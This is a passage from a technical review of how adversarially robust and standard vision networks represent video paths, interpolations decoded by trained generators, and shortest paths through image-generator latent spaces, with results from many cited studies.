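A straighter path should make the missing frames easier to recover, and on average the robust networks did better on both measures. The individual clips show a different pattern. The table compares the standard network with the ℓ2 network trained at ε = 3:

| Clip | Curvature change, standard | Curvature change, robust | SSIM, standard | SSIM, robust |
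|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | +49° | +17° | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Prairie | +50° | +30° | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Smile | +11° | −25° | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Leaves in the wind | −59° | −73° | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Egomotion | −35° | −55° | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The robust network tended to recover frames less well in the clips it straightened more. Across all 11 clips, the correlation between curvature change and SSIM is about +0.68. For example, the network straightened "egomotion" by 55° and recovered its frames badly. It recovered the frames of "water" very well, even though it made that clip's path more curved than it was in pixels.

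Much of this probably comes from the clips themselves, because the standard network shows a similar pattern. Large, irregular movements may make a clip's path in pixels very curved, which leaves more room for straightening, and may also make its middle frames hard to reconstruct. Subtracting the standard network's values removes part of this effect. The correlation between the robust network's extra straightening and its gain in SSIM is then about 0.26 in the expected direction, which is too weak to mean much with only 11 clips.

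The training that straightened the clips most did not produce the highest mean SSIM. The strongest noise training straightened them by 20° on average but reached a mean SSIM of only 0.45, while adversarial training with ε = 3 straightened them by 16° and reached 0.58. However, these curvature figures apparently average over the network's layers, while the inversions used only the representation near the output.

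Even in a single layer, curvature doesn't determine how far the filmed frames lie from the interpolated targets. Consider two paths of ten equal steps that both have a curvature of 10°, meaning they turn by 10° at every frame. If the first always turns the same way, it forms an arc, and its middle frame lies about two step lengths from the straight line between its ends. If the second alternates between left and right turns, it stays within a tenth of a step of the line between its ends, which is nearly ideal for interpolation.

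Spacing also matters, because curvature doesn't depend on step length. A straight path can cover most of its distance in a single step, in which case the filmed frames won't match evenly spaced targets. Measuring the distance between each filmed frame's representation and its interpolated target would test the match directly and would also distinguish faults in the representation from faults in the search for pixels.

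### Training a network to be straight

If robust training tends to straighten video, training for straightness might also make a network robust. In 2024, Niu, Savin and Simoncelli, in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, tested this without labels or attacks. Their training rewards successive steps for pointing in the same direction:

$$L_{\text{straight}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(z_{t+1}-z_t)\cdot(z_{t+2}-z_{t+1})}{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|\,\|z_{t+2}-z_{t+1}\|}\right]$$

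Here z_t is the representation of frame t. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every step continues in the same direction. A network could achieve this by mapping all videos onto one line, whatever they show. Niu and colleagues therefore added two terms that keep each number in the representation varying and discourage different numbers from carrying the same information.

They made their own training sequences by gradually moving, enlarging or rotating still images. For CIFAR-10, each sequence had three frames and also included gradual changes in colour and brightness. For comparison, they trained the same architecture to give every frame in a sequence the same representation, a common approach called invariance training.

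The straightened network and the invariance-trained network were about equally accurate on unaltered photographs. The straightened network was more accurate under Gaussian noise, adversarial attacks of every size tested, and many other kinds of corruption. The invariance-trained network was more accurate under fog and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, all of which resemble the changes it was trained to ignore.

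Niu and colleagues then added a small reward for straightness to four existing methods of training without labels. In all four, the representations became straighter than the pixels, and they were more resistant to attack than without the reward. The largest attacks had an ℓ2 length of 0.4. The experiments therefore show that straightness improves robustness, but not that it can replace adversarial training.

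The straightened representation also kept information that training for invariance discards. In experiments with handwritten digits, Niu and colleagues could recover a digit's position, size and orientation from the representation. They predicted the next representation by repeating the last step, z_{t+2} = 2z_{t+1} − z_t, and a separately trained network turned the prediction into a recognisable image. The predictions failed when a digit bounced off an edge or suddenly began to shrink. When the researchers shuffled the frames during training, the network learned little of use.

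In the layer-by-layer measurements, linear operations increased straightness, while the steps that set negative values to zero usually reduced it. But linear operations alone would leave fades perfectly straight, and the network has to bend them while it straightens real movement.

Niu and colleagues predicted later frames from two frames of the same object, and drew them with a network that had learned what digits look like. They did not search for pixels that match points between two given images. Running Toosi and Issa's test on a network trained for straightness would show whether the missing frames can be recovered without adversarial or noise training.

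### Curvature in recent encoders

DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 encoder that Gupta and colleagues tested, doesn't produce straight paths. In *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its curvature on the first 50 frames of videos from the DAVIS collection. The average was 103.28°, between the values for random steps and for unrelated random points. Their own encoder, CroBo, produced straighter paths, with a curvature of 75.4°.

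CroBo learns by compressing a whole picture into one vector and using that vector to fill in a mostly hidden crop of the same picture. For this to work, the vector has to record what is in the scene and where. The lower curvature may come from keeping track of position, as in the example of the moving dot. It doesn't come from learning the order of frames, since each training example uses only one frame of video.

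Lee and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained network. They also reported curvature itself rather than its change from pixels, so their figures aren't comparable with the human 30°. Still, a 28° difference between two encoders on the same videos is large.

An encoder's paths can carry information about movement even when they are highly curved. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) compared 65 pairs of computer-generated videos in which one video obeyed the laws of physics and the other broke them, for example by failing to conserve momentum. The impossible videos had higher average curvature at every layer tested in DINOv2, DINOv3 and two networks modelled on the visual cortex, one of them a VOneNet.

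This comparison is between videos, so DINOv2 may still bend the paths of both kinds strongly. Some violations involve sudden jumps, which could bend the path in almost any representation, including the pixels. The result shows that these encoders respond to irregular change, but not that a search could use them to recover a clip's missing frames.

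## Images produced by trained decoders

A search over pixels can fail even when a representation arranges images sensibly, because the search depends on the network's gradients and on the seed. Researchers can avoid both dependencies by training a second network, called a decoder, to turn representations back into images, using many photographs paired with their representations. They then give the decoder an interpolated representation, and it outputs the blended image.

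### What the decoder contributes

A basic decoder does not use the gradients of the network under study, so if bad gradients were a standard network's only problem, a decoder would produce good blends from its representations. The decoder's images tend to be realistic because it was trained on photographs.

This makes the decoder a natural-image prior, much stronger than Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty. Even if a representation merely copied the pixels, so that interpolating between two animals overlaid their images, a decoder trained to produce realistic pictures could turn the overlay into a single animal. A viewer would then wrongly attribute the result to the representation. A gradual sequence is also weak evidence about the representation, because a decoder is a continuous function, so small enough steps in its input produce small changes in its output.

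A decoder can also produce an image whose representation differs from the target representation, because, unlike a pixel search, it doesn't measure the difference. The risk is greater for interpolated representations, because researchers usually train decoders only on representations of real photographs. They can measure the difference by encoding the decoded image and comparing the result with the target.

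The errors in a decoded image depend on how the decoder was trained. A decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error does best by producing the average of all the images that fit a representation. Suppose a representation records that a strip contains one bright dot but not whether the dot is at position 2 or position 8. The average has a half-bright dot at each position, so in this case the decoder causes the ghosting. A decoder trained for realism would show one dot at one of the two positions, and a viewer could not tell from a single picture that the representation leaves the position open.

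### Reconstructing photographs from class scores

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a decoder to compare standard and robust networks. Their representation was the logits, the 1,000 class scores that an ImageNet classifier converts to probabilities in its last step. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already decoded logits in 2016, but a person could identify the object in only about half of their eleven published examples.

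The new decoder was based on BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that normally produces an image from a class label. Teterwak and colleagues gave it the whole vector of logits, z, together with 120 random numbers that allow several different images for the same logits. In each normalisation layer of the generator, the logits set the scale γ and the offset β of every channel:

$$y' = \frac{y - \text{mean}(y)}{\text{sd}(y)}\,\gamma(z) + \beta(z)$$

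During training, a second network, the discriminator, scores each image x:

$$D(x, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top \Psi(x)$$

Here Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image. The w₁ term rewards images that look natural, and the W₂z term rewards images that fit the logits. The generator learns to produce images that score highly on the sum, so the w₁ term is a natural-image prior in the training objective.

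They trained one decoder for a standard ResNet-152, one for an adversarially trained ResNet-152, and one for Inception-V3, another standard network. All the images were 64 by 64 pixels. Four people then looked at 64 test photographs, each with two reconstructions, and chose the reconstruction that was closer to the original. They preferred the robust network's reconstruction to the standard one's 76.5% of the time. Between the two standard networks, the choice was nearly even, with 52.7% for the ResNet. LPIPS gave a similar ranking of the networks:

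| Network | Decoder | LPIPS distance to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | Teterwak and colleagues | 0.314 |
| Robust ResNet-152 | Dosovitskiy and Brox | 0.309 |
| Standard ResNet-152 | Teterwak and colleagues | 0.376 |
| Standard Inception-V3 | Teterwak and colleagues | 0.388 |

The first two rows compare two decoders that produced images from the logits of the same robust network. People preferred the newer decoder's images 87.5% of the time, so changing the decoder affected their choices more than adversarial training did. The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, probably because Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to minimise a very similar score.

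### More visible detail or better gradients

Engstrom and colleagues' inversions may have worked better in robust networks because the gradients led the search towards visible changes, or because the representation held more visible detail. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder doesn't use the classifier's gradients, even in training, so better gradients can't explain why people preferred the reconstructions from robust classifiers. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier's logits hold more information about the individual photograph.

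The earlier two-number example suggests how this can happen. In that example, r = p + 10n in the standard network and r = p + 0.1n in the robust one. If the invisible number n typically varies by about 1 between photographs, knowing r leaves the visible number p uncertain by about 10 in the standard network and by about 0.1 in the robust one. A decoder would therefore recover p far more accurately from the robust representation. Sensitivity to invisible details can harm a decoder as well as a search.

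In a real network, a better decoder might separate the visible details from the invisible ones by comparing many logits. The experiment shows that one kind of decoder recovered more from robust logits than from standard ones, but not that the standard logits lack the information. It also doesn't rule out better gradients as an additional cause of the 2019 results.

Teterwak and colleagues also decoded the logits of adversarial examples. In the standard network, the reconstruction from an attacked photograph of a fire engine had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. In the robust network, shapes stayed largely intact even when the attack changed the label. Changing only the random numbers also altered the reconstructions less in the robust network. In both networks, changing these numbers could flip an image left to right but not upside down, perhaps because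 the classifiers had trained on mirrored photographs.

Rotating the input photographs by 90 degrees showed the decoder's limits most clearly. The reconstructed animals were badly distorted, while textures such as undergrowth came out fairly well. Animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, so the classifier, the decoder or both may have failed on the unfamiliar orientation. If an animal were distorted in an image interpolated halfway between two photographs, the cause would be just as hard to identify.

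Many reconstructions did not reproduce the logits they were made from. Teterwak and colleagues passed 500 reconstructions back through the classifiers. For photographs it had labelled correctly, the robust network gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time, and the standard network did so 49% of the time.

### Interpolating between logits

Teterwak and colleagues interpolated between the logits of two photographs and decoded the results, keeping the random numbers fixed. Both networks gave natural-looking images at every step, and the robust network's sequence was smoother. They judged the sequences by eye, and printed one pair in the main text and more in the supplement.

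The standard network succeeded here, but Engstrom and colleagues found that its frames looked like pixel blends. They used the penultimate layer and larger images, so the experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the new sequences can look natural without adversarial training, and much of that look probably comes from the decoder. The difference in smoothness is better evidence about the networks, because both decoders had the same design.

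The robust network's sequences may have been smoother because the content of its reconstructions changes less over the same distance along a straight line through its logits. When Teterwak and colleagues added random noise of the same size to both networks' logits, the content of the reconstructions changed much more for the standard network.

Averaging also shortens vectors. The midpoint of two equally long logit vectors at right angles is only 0.71 times as long as either vector. Teterwak and colleagues multiplied the logits by several factors, including one of about 0.71. In the robust network, this changed little except contrast and sharpness, but in the standard network the content also seemed to change slightly. A soft-looking frame in the middle of a robust sequence may therefore reflect a shorter vector, even if the vector's direction corresponds to a sensible scene.

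### Decoders without a reward for realism

The robust advantage persists with a simpler decoder in most tests, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a powerful generator. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) built decoders that reversed the layers of the network under study. For AlexNet, they decoded the last convolutional layer, which still records roughly where things are in the image, and trained the decoder with three combinations of losses.

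The pixel loss is the average difference between the reconstruction and the original photograph. The feature loss passes the reconstruction back through AlexNet and compares the resulting representation with the target representation. The GAN loss is lower when a discriminator classifies the reconstruction as a real photograph.

| Losses used for training | SSIM, standard | SSIM, robust | LPIPS, standard | LPIPS, robust |
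|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.454 | 0.505 | 0.624 | 0.596 |
| Pixel and feature | 0.103 | 0.284 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Pixel, feature and GAN | 0.307 | 0.358 | 0.547 | 0.567 |

With the pixel loss alone, training does not reward realism as such, and no gradients pass through AlexNet. The robust representation still gives somewhat better reconstructions. This result supports Teterwak and colleagues' conclusion with a much simpler decoder and a different layer.

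The feature loss does send gradients through AlexNet. Adding it widened the SSIM gap between the robust and standard networks from 0.05 to 0.18, mainly because the standard network's reconstructions became much worse. The decoder may have learned to match the standard network's features with patterns that don't resemble the photograph, much as a pixel search does. If so, robust networks benefit both from more recoverable detail and from better gradients. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues did not design the comparison to separate these two causes, so this is only one possible reading of their results.

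With the GAN loss added, the standard network had the better LPIPS score, although the robust network still had the better SSIM score. Rewarding realism can therefore reduce or reverse a measured difference between two networks.

Similar decoders for VGG-16, trained with the pixel and feature losses, gave an LPIPS of 0.225 for the robust network and 0.327 for the standard one. The robust VGG-16 classified images less accurately (48.7% against 65.0%). Rojas-Gomez and colleagues used their decoders for tasks such as removing noise and transferring artistic style, but did not test whether the robust network's advantage extends to points between two photographs.

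### Decoders for encoders trained without labels

Diffusion models have since made much larger and more detailed images possible. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) introduced a decoder called RCDM (representation-conditioned diffusion model). In training, the decoder receives a noisy photograph and the representation of the clean one, and learns to predict the noise. To decode a representation, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps, guided by the representation.

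Different starting noise gives different images for the same representation. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) states that whatever stays the same across these images is in the representation, and whatever varies is not. This rule can mislead when the decoder fills in something that nearly all photographs share. For example, every decoded dog may have a nose because dogs in photographs have noses, even if the representation contains no information about the encoded dog's nose.

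Bordes and colleagues applied RCDM to a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses neither labels nor adversarial attacks. They encoded the generated images and looked for the closest match to each among 50,000 validation photographs. The photograph that supplied the representation was almost always the closest, with an average rank of 1.00. This is a more direct check than comparing labels, but it doesn't show that the match is exact, because the closest photograph can still be some distance away.

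Bordes and colleagues then decoded points on the straight line between the representations of two photographs. The resulting images were recognisable, even where a point combined features that rarely occur together. They take this as evidence that the decoder had not just memorised its training images. An encoder without adversarial training can therefore produce sensible-looking blends, at least with a strong decoder.

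This can be true even though Gupta and colleagues found that nearly blank images can score highly against a target in DINOv3, a later encoder from the same family. Many images can have nearly the same representation. A decoder can show that at least one realistic image lies near the interpolated point, provided that someone encodes the image again and measures the distance. A pixel search with no natural-image prior is a stricter test because the network's own gradients must lead to such an image, so a standard encoder could pass the decoder's test but fail this one.

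In Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, a similar decoder produced a smoother transition between two images than Stable Diffusion did between two text prompts. The Stable Diffusion sequence, from a dog wearing a hat to a monkey wearing a hat, changed abruptly just past the middle. This preliminary comparison used one printed example per method, and the examples showed different subjects.

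The training data can influence a decoded image. When Karthikeyan and colleagues added the average representation of bald faces to a woman's representation, the decoded face could become male, because most of the bald people in the dataset were men. During interpolation, a feature absent from both photographs might likewise appear because it often accompanies the other features in the training data.

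### Training the encoder and the generator together

Researchers usually freeze the encoder before they train the decoder, so the decoder can't affect the representation. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (Balmaseda, Lin and Yang, October 2026) presents SCION, which trains both in one model without labels. A contrastive loss trains the vector that describes an image by pulling together altered versions of one photograph and pushing apart different photographs. The generator's loss doesn't act on this vector directly, but it changes the layers that compute it. SCION's sequences are therefore evidence about a representation that developed alongside a generator, and the findings may not apply to an ordinary encoder.

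Balmaseda and colleagues avoided the shortening that comes with averaging by rotating gradually from one vector's direction to the other's and interpolating the length separately. They kept the starting noise fixed along each sequence so that only the representation changed. They also used a setting called guidance, which doubled the representation's effect on each step of the generator.

Five of the sequences from Balmaseda and colleagues connect photographs within a class, and four connect photographs from different classes, such as a bottle and a dog. Between classes, structures from the two endpoints blended, and the researchers caution that the intermediate images need not be plausible objects. Even a strong generator that had trained on the endpoint photographs evidently doesn't turn every interpolated representation into a realistic scene, although the failures could come from the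 generator as well as from the representation.

Balmaseda and colleagues also interpolated between photographs of flower buds and open flowers, using five pairs that they selected. The buds appeared to open, though their colours and details sometimes drifted. The bud and the open flower in a pair could be from different plants, so these sequences have no correct midpoint, unlike those in the video experiments.

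### What current encoders retain

A decoder can also measure what an encoder keeps, without any interpolation. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the features of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP, using only squared pixel error as the loss. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were more faithful at all four image sizes tested. Neither encoder had adversarial training, so other kinds of training can also increase the visible detail a decoder recovers.

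These encoders output a grid of vectors. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the grid contains 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the photograph, so good reconstruction is less surprising than it would be from 2,048 numbers. But Allakhverdov and colleagues also found that applying one fixed rotation or reflection to every vector in the grid swapped red and blue in the decoded image. This regularity in how the representation encodes colour does not guarantee that it has a sensible point between a dog and a cat.

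### Smooth pictures with jagged paths

A gradual sequence of realistic images need not follow a straight path in another network's representation space. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) interpolated between text prompts in SDXL, a diffusion model that generates images from text. For example, they moved in a straight line from the vector for "Person" to the vector for "Old person", keeping the starting noise fixed. The images changed smoothly, but their CLIP encodings followed a path that was far from straight.

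They repeated this for 700 sequences between different concepts. In CLIP's image representation, the direct distance between the two ends was on average only 17% of the length of the path. The average cosine between successive steps was −0.47, which corresponds to a turn of about 118° at each frame.

Skierś and colleagues describe these paths as highly curved, but the figures could also mean that they jitter. Suppose that the representation moves steadily by a distance d per frame, and that each frame also has an independent random error of typical length σ. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine between successive steps is then approximately

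$$\frac{d^2 - \sigma^2}{d^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

Without steady movement, the cosine would be −0.5, as it is for unrelated random points. A cosine of −0.47 would mean that the steady movement per frame is only about a fifth as large as the jitter. CLIP may be reacting to small details that change irregularly between frames, while a viewer notices only the gradual ageing of a face. The cosine can't distinguish such a sequence from one that really makes large, irregular changes. Skierś and colleagues did not ask people whether all 700 sequences looked smooth.

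In either case, a smooth sequence from a generator is poor evidence that an encoder represents the change as a straight line. Encoding the same pictures with an adversarially trained network would show whether that training reduces the jitter. The measurement also needs a comparison with the paths' curvature in pixel space, as in the video studies.

### Directions in which decoding fails

The concern that a decoder will make anything look realistic is only partly justified. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* tests what happens when an encoder's features move in different directions, using *FeatInv* (2025), a diffusion decoder that works from a full grid of features. The study decoded each movement that its learned maps predicted for an edit, such as a new car colour, along with movements in random directions at half, equal and twice the length.

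In ConvNeXt, the learned directions gave better reconstructions than the random ones at every length, even when the random movement was only half as long. In SwinV2, a vision transformer trained with labels, and in DINOv3, random movements of half the length did as well as the learned ones or slightly better. When the random movements were equally long or longer, the learned directions did better, and their advantage grew with the length of the random movements. None of the three encoders was adversarially trained.

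The decoder did not produce realistic images from every altered representation, and its success depended on the encoder. Realistic images along an interpolated path are therefore some evidence that the path stays among representations the decoder can handle. But the study could not establish how much of the learned directions' advantage came from the maps and how much from *FeatInv*, which had been trained on features of real images. A line between two photographs also differs from both a learned edit and a random direction. Comparing images decoded along the line with images decoded after random movements of the same length, in a standard and a robust network, would show whether following the line makes the images more realistic.

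## Paths through an image generator under standard and robust distances

When a trained decoder produces a good blend, it is hard to tell how much the representation contributed. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the network under study only to supply a distance between images. They then search the images that a fixed, already trained generator can produce for a gradual path that minimises this distance.

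The generator is a strong natural-image prior, but it stays the same when researchers change the network that defines the distance. If a standard and a robust network lead to different paths between the same two images, the difference comes from the distances or from how well the search minimised them.

### Latent space and the pullback metric

A generator g turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image g(z). Its latent space is the set of all such lists. In StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, a latent vector has 512 numbers. Similar latent vectors usually give similar images, so the simplest path from an image of a dog to an image of a cat is the straight line between their latent vectors.

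Equal steps along that line need not produce equal changes in the picture. A better measure of a small step dz is how much it changes the image's representation. The generator's Jacobian, J_g, converts the step into a change in pixels, and the network's Jacobian, J_R, converts that into a change in the representation. The squared size of the result is

$$\|J_R J_g\,dz\|_2^2 = dz^\top G(z)\,dz, \quad\text{where}\quad G(z) = J_g^\top J_R^\top J_R J_g$$

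Mathematicians call G(z) a pullback metric because it carries a distance between representations back to the latent space. Straight latent lines would be the shortest paths if G were the same everywhere, but in a real generator G varies, so a detour can be shorter. Suppose a step of length 1 changes the representation by 1 in most of the latent space but by 3 in one region. A path through 4 units of that region has length 12 under G, while an 8-unit route around it has length 8.

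In practice, researchers choose a series of latent vectors z₀ to z_T, fix the first and last, and adjust the others to minimise the energy

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \| R(g(z_i)) - R(g(z_{i-1})) \|_2^2$$

This is the path energy of Hénaff and Simoncelli, except that the search adjusts latent vectors instead of pixels. A search over pixels can lower the energy by adding an invisible pattern to a pixel blend, but a search over latent vectors can do so only if the generator can produce that pattern.

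### From pixel distance to network features

Laine (2018) explained in *Feature-Based Metrics for Exploring the Latent Space of Generative Models* why pixel distance is a poor choice here. The shortest path in pixel space is a cross-fade between the two images, so minimising pixel energy finds the sequence of generated images closest to a fade.

Laine used features from VGG-19, a standard classifier. The distance between two images was the sum of the squared differences between their features in five layers, with each layer's total divided by its number of activations. The generator was a GAN trained on celebrity faces, and each path had 32 steps. Faces in the middle of the path lost contrast with pixel distance, as they would in a fade, and became darker with VGG distance.

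The darkening may occur because averaging shortens the midpoint. A darker image tends to produce smaller activations, which can bring it closer to that midpoint. Laine removed the effect by giving all the images the same average brightness and contrast before measuring distances. In the printed examples, the corrected VGG distance gave the most natural-looking paths. Straight latent lines and paths based on pixel distance both tended to show features that neither endpoint had.

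Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN and turned the same idea into a score for generators. Perceptual path length measures how fast the picture changes along direct latent paths:

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\; d\big(g(z(t)),\; g(z(t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

Here z(t) is the point a fraction t of the way along a path, ε is 0.0001, and d is the LPIPS distance, computed with VGG-16. For tiny steps, d grows with the square of the step size, so the formula divides by ε². The average covers 100,000 random samples.

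StyleGAN first converts z into a second latent vector, w, which then controls the image. Karras and colleagues added this stage to an older type of generator and measured direct paths in both spaces. The score was 896.2 between z vectors and 324.5 between w vectors. The generator was the same, so how smooth a direct path looks depends heavily on its latent space.

Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, searched for shorter paths in a small generator of handwritten digits. They chose straight lines along which the image changed fastest and found replacements that were about 10% shorter on average, though the reduction varied widely between parts of the latent space. They conclude that a few hand-picked interpolations are weak evidence about a generator.

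Michelis and Becker also measured distance using a digit classifier's output. The new path skipped several digits that the ordinary shortest path had passed through. Changes within a class hardly affect a classifier's output, so the shortest path under this distance is the one that crosses the fewest classes. When the distance is taken from a network's last step, the shortest path can therefore change suddenly from a dog to a cat rather than gradually.

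### Why feature distances can produce blur

Network features do not reliably prevent fading. Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested pixel and VGG distances on a face generator of the kind Laine had used. Both distances gave direct paths, but the images along them were often blurry, and VGG was only slightly better. The blur worsened as the search continued, so they stopped the search early.

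A path restricted to images that a generator can produce may still include unrealistic ones, because a generator can produce blurry faces. Petzka and colleagues judged that perhaps 20% of the faces in one set of random samples were quite unrealistic.

They then measured each kind of path with both distances. The VGG paths also had small pixel differences, and the pixel paths had VGG differences about as small as those of the VGG paths, or slightly smaller in the middle of the path. A fade keeps the pixels from changing much, which is one way to keep the features from changing much. The same reasoning applies to any network with limited sensitivity, including a robust one, so it gives no reason to expect a robust distance to avoid the blur.

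Petzka and colleagues added a penalty for images that the GAN's own discriminator scored as unrealistic. *Realism Index* (Struski, Tabor and colleagues, 2019) had also combined path length with a measure of realism. The discriminator penalty made the faces sharper, but the discriminator was unreliable. A tiny latent change with no significant visible effect could move its scores across much of their range, and one version pulled the paths towards bright lighting and white faces. The penalty is also a second natural-image prior, so a sharp result is weaker evidence about the VGG features.

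### Four paths between the same endpoints

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues compared a standard and a robust distance. They used StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 generators of animal and human faces, and trained encoders to find latent vectors for real photographs. The dog and the cat from the earlier examples could therefore serve as endpoints.

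Their distance combines five groups of layers from a ResNet-50, from the first to the last, and divides each group's squared differences by its number of activations. The robust version uses an adversarially trained network from Engstrom and colleagues' library, with an ℓ2 limit of 3. The standard version combines the same layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. The table summarises how Zaher and colleagues describe the StyleGAN2 paths:

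| What the path minimises | Appearance of the images in between |
|---|---|
| Latent distance (a straight line) | Ambiguous classes, warped shapes, deformed textures |
| Pixel distance | Incoherent blends of features from both ends |
| Standard ResNet-50 distance | More sensible content, but with fading, shifts in lighting and sudden changes of class |
| Robust ResNet-50 distance | Smooth changes with consistent content |

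The methods ranked in the same order on StyleGAN3. Straight lines and pixel distance produced ambiguous hybrids of animals, and the standard network reduced these faults but did not eliminate them. With the robust network, the animals changed cleanly from one class to another, and human faces changed gradually without drifting to an unrelated identity.

This comparison isolates the effect of training better than the decoder studies do, because the generator, endpoints and architecture stay the same and no decoder has to learn from either representation. The standard network's partial success also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that its features match human judgements better than pixels do.

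Zaher and colleagues judged the paths by eye from a few printed image pairs. The fading and lighting shifts in the standard paths resemble the darkening that Laine found with VGG-19. Equalising brightness and contrast before measuring distances, as Laine did, might remove some of these shifts and narrow the gap between the standard and robust networks.

A poor path could also mean that the search failed. The search follows gradients through the network and the generator, starting from the straight latent line, so it may stop at a path that is far from the shortest. Measuring the robust path with the standard distance would help to check this. If the robust path had a lower standard energy than the standard path, the search had missed a better solution, and if it had a higher one, the flawed sequence is shorter under the standard distance. Petzka and colleagues' comparison of pixel and VGG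 paths shows that such a check is practical, and it revealed that their VGG search had not finished.

### Smoothness scores and other robust networks

Zaher and colleagues also measured the smoothness of paths from a photograph to an altered version of it. They calculated the average LPIPS distance between neighbouring images, then repeated this with R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS built on a robust network.

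| Path | Average LPIPS step | Average R-LPIPS step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight latent line | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Curved latent path (spherical interpolation) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Shortest path under the robust distance | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The table has no path for the standard ResNet-50 distance, so it shows the benefit of optimising a path but not the benefit of robust training. The figures for the latent paths are also surprisingly large. A single step of 0.51 would be about twice the average LPIPS distance between a photograph and its altered version in the main results on the same dataset, which was 0.24. The straight lines may have passed through very different images, or the two measurements may have used different examples. In either case, the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

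Another test replaced the robust ResNet-50 with a robust vision transformer, XCiT-S12. The score was R-FID, which uses a robust network's features to compare the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. With features from early layers only, the ResNet-50 scored 12.2 and the transformer 13.8. With all the selected layers, they scored 7.1 and 8.3. The method works with more than one robust architecture and benefits from deeper layers. However, this test didn't include a standard network either. The same ResNet-50 configuration scored 9.1 in the main results, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

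### Counterfactual images

Zaher and colleagues developed the method to produce counterfactual images, which are photographs altered to show what would have to change for a classifier to give a different label. A counterfactual for a cat photograph might show the same animal with a dog's muzzle and ears. The method can also produce an adversarial example, and the choice of distance largely determines which one results.

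The search first finds the shortest robust path from the photograph to an arbitrary image of the target class. It then lets the endpoint move, and minimises the path energy together with the classifier's error on the target label. At regular intervals, it moves the endpoint back to the closest image on the path that already has the target label, which pulls the result towards the original photograph.

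They compared this method, called PCG, with four others that search the same latent space from the original photograph. The results for animal faces with StyleGAN2 were:

| Method | Distance or metric | LPIPS from the original | R-LPIPS from the original | R-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixels | 0.85 | 0.67 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | None | 0.93 | 0.79 | 46.7 |
| RSGD | Pixel pullback | 0.61 | 0.68 | 37.8 |
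| RSGD-C | Pullback from the standard classifier | 0.59 | 0.53 | 28.3 |
| PCG | Robust pullback | 0.24 | 0.17 | 9.1 |

All five methods changed the label in 92 to 98% of cases, but PCG's altered images stayed much closer to the originals. PCG also had the best score on ordinary LPIPS, which uses no robust network, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on scoring with robust features.

The size of PCG's advantage still depends on how distance is measured. Zaher and colleagues scored the results with separate networks from the one used in PCG's optimisation. With a standard network, VGG-16, PCG's images were 0.53 from the originals and the best of the other methods' were 0.65. With a robust network, Inception-V3, the distances were 0.31 and 1.75. Two robust networks may be insensitive to many of the same changes, so the robust test isn't fully independent. In ℓ2 pixel distance, REVISE came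 closer to the originals than PCG did, at 0.73 against 1.14, as expected of a method that minimises pixel distance.

Apart from its distance, PCG differs from the other methods in that it optimises a whole path, starts with a real example of the target class, and repeatedly moves the endpoint closer. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. Running PCG with the standard ResNet-50 distance would isolate the effect of robust training, but the published tables don't include that combination.

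In a separate test, raising the starting weight on the classifier's error from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased PCG's LPIPS distance from 0.21 to 0.51, while the share of images that kept the target label rose only from 95% to 97%. Even 0.51 is below the other methods' scores, though this test covered a selected subset of images.

Zaher and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of robust training by running VSGD, which uses no distance, on a standard classifier and on one fine-tuned from the robust ResNet-50. With the robust classifier, LPIPS fell from 0.89 to 0.41 and R-FID from 39.7 to 16.6. The images looked more like real animals, although some had irregular fur or facial features. The generator and search method were the same, so most of the improvement probably comes from the robust classifier's gradients. This agrees with the pixel searches of Engstrom and colleagues, but the comparison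 tested changes made to reach a label, so it provides little evidence about the points between two given photographs.

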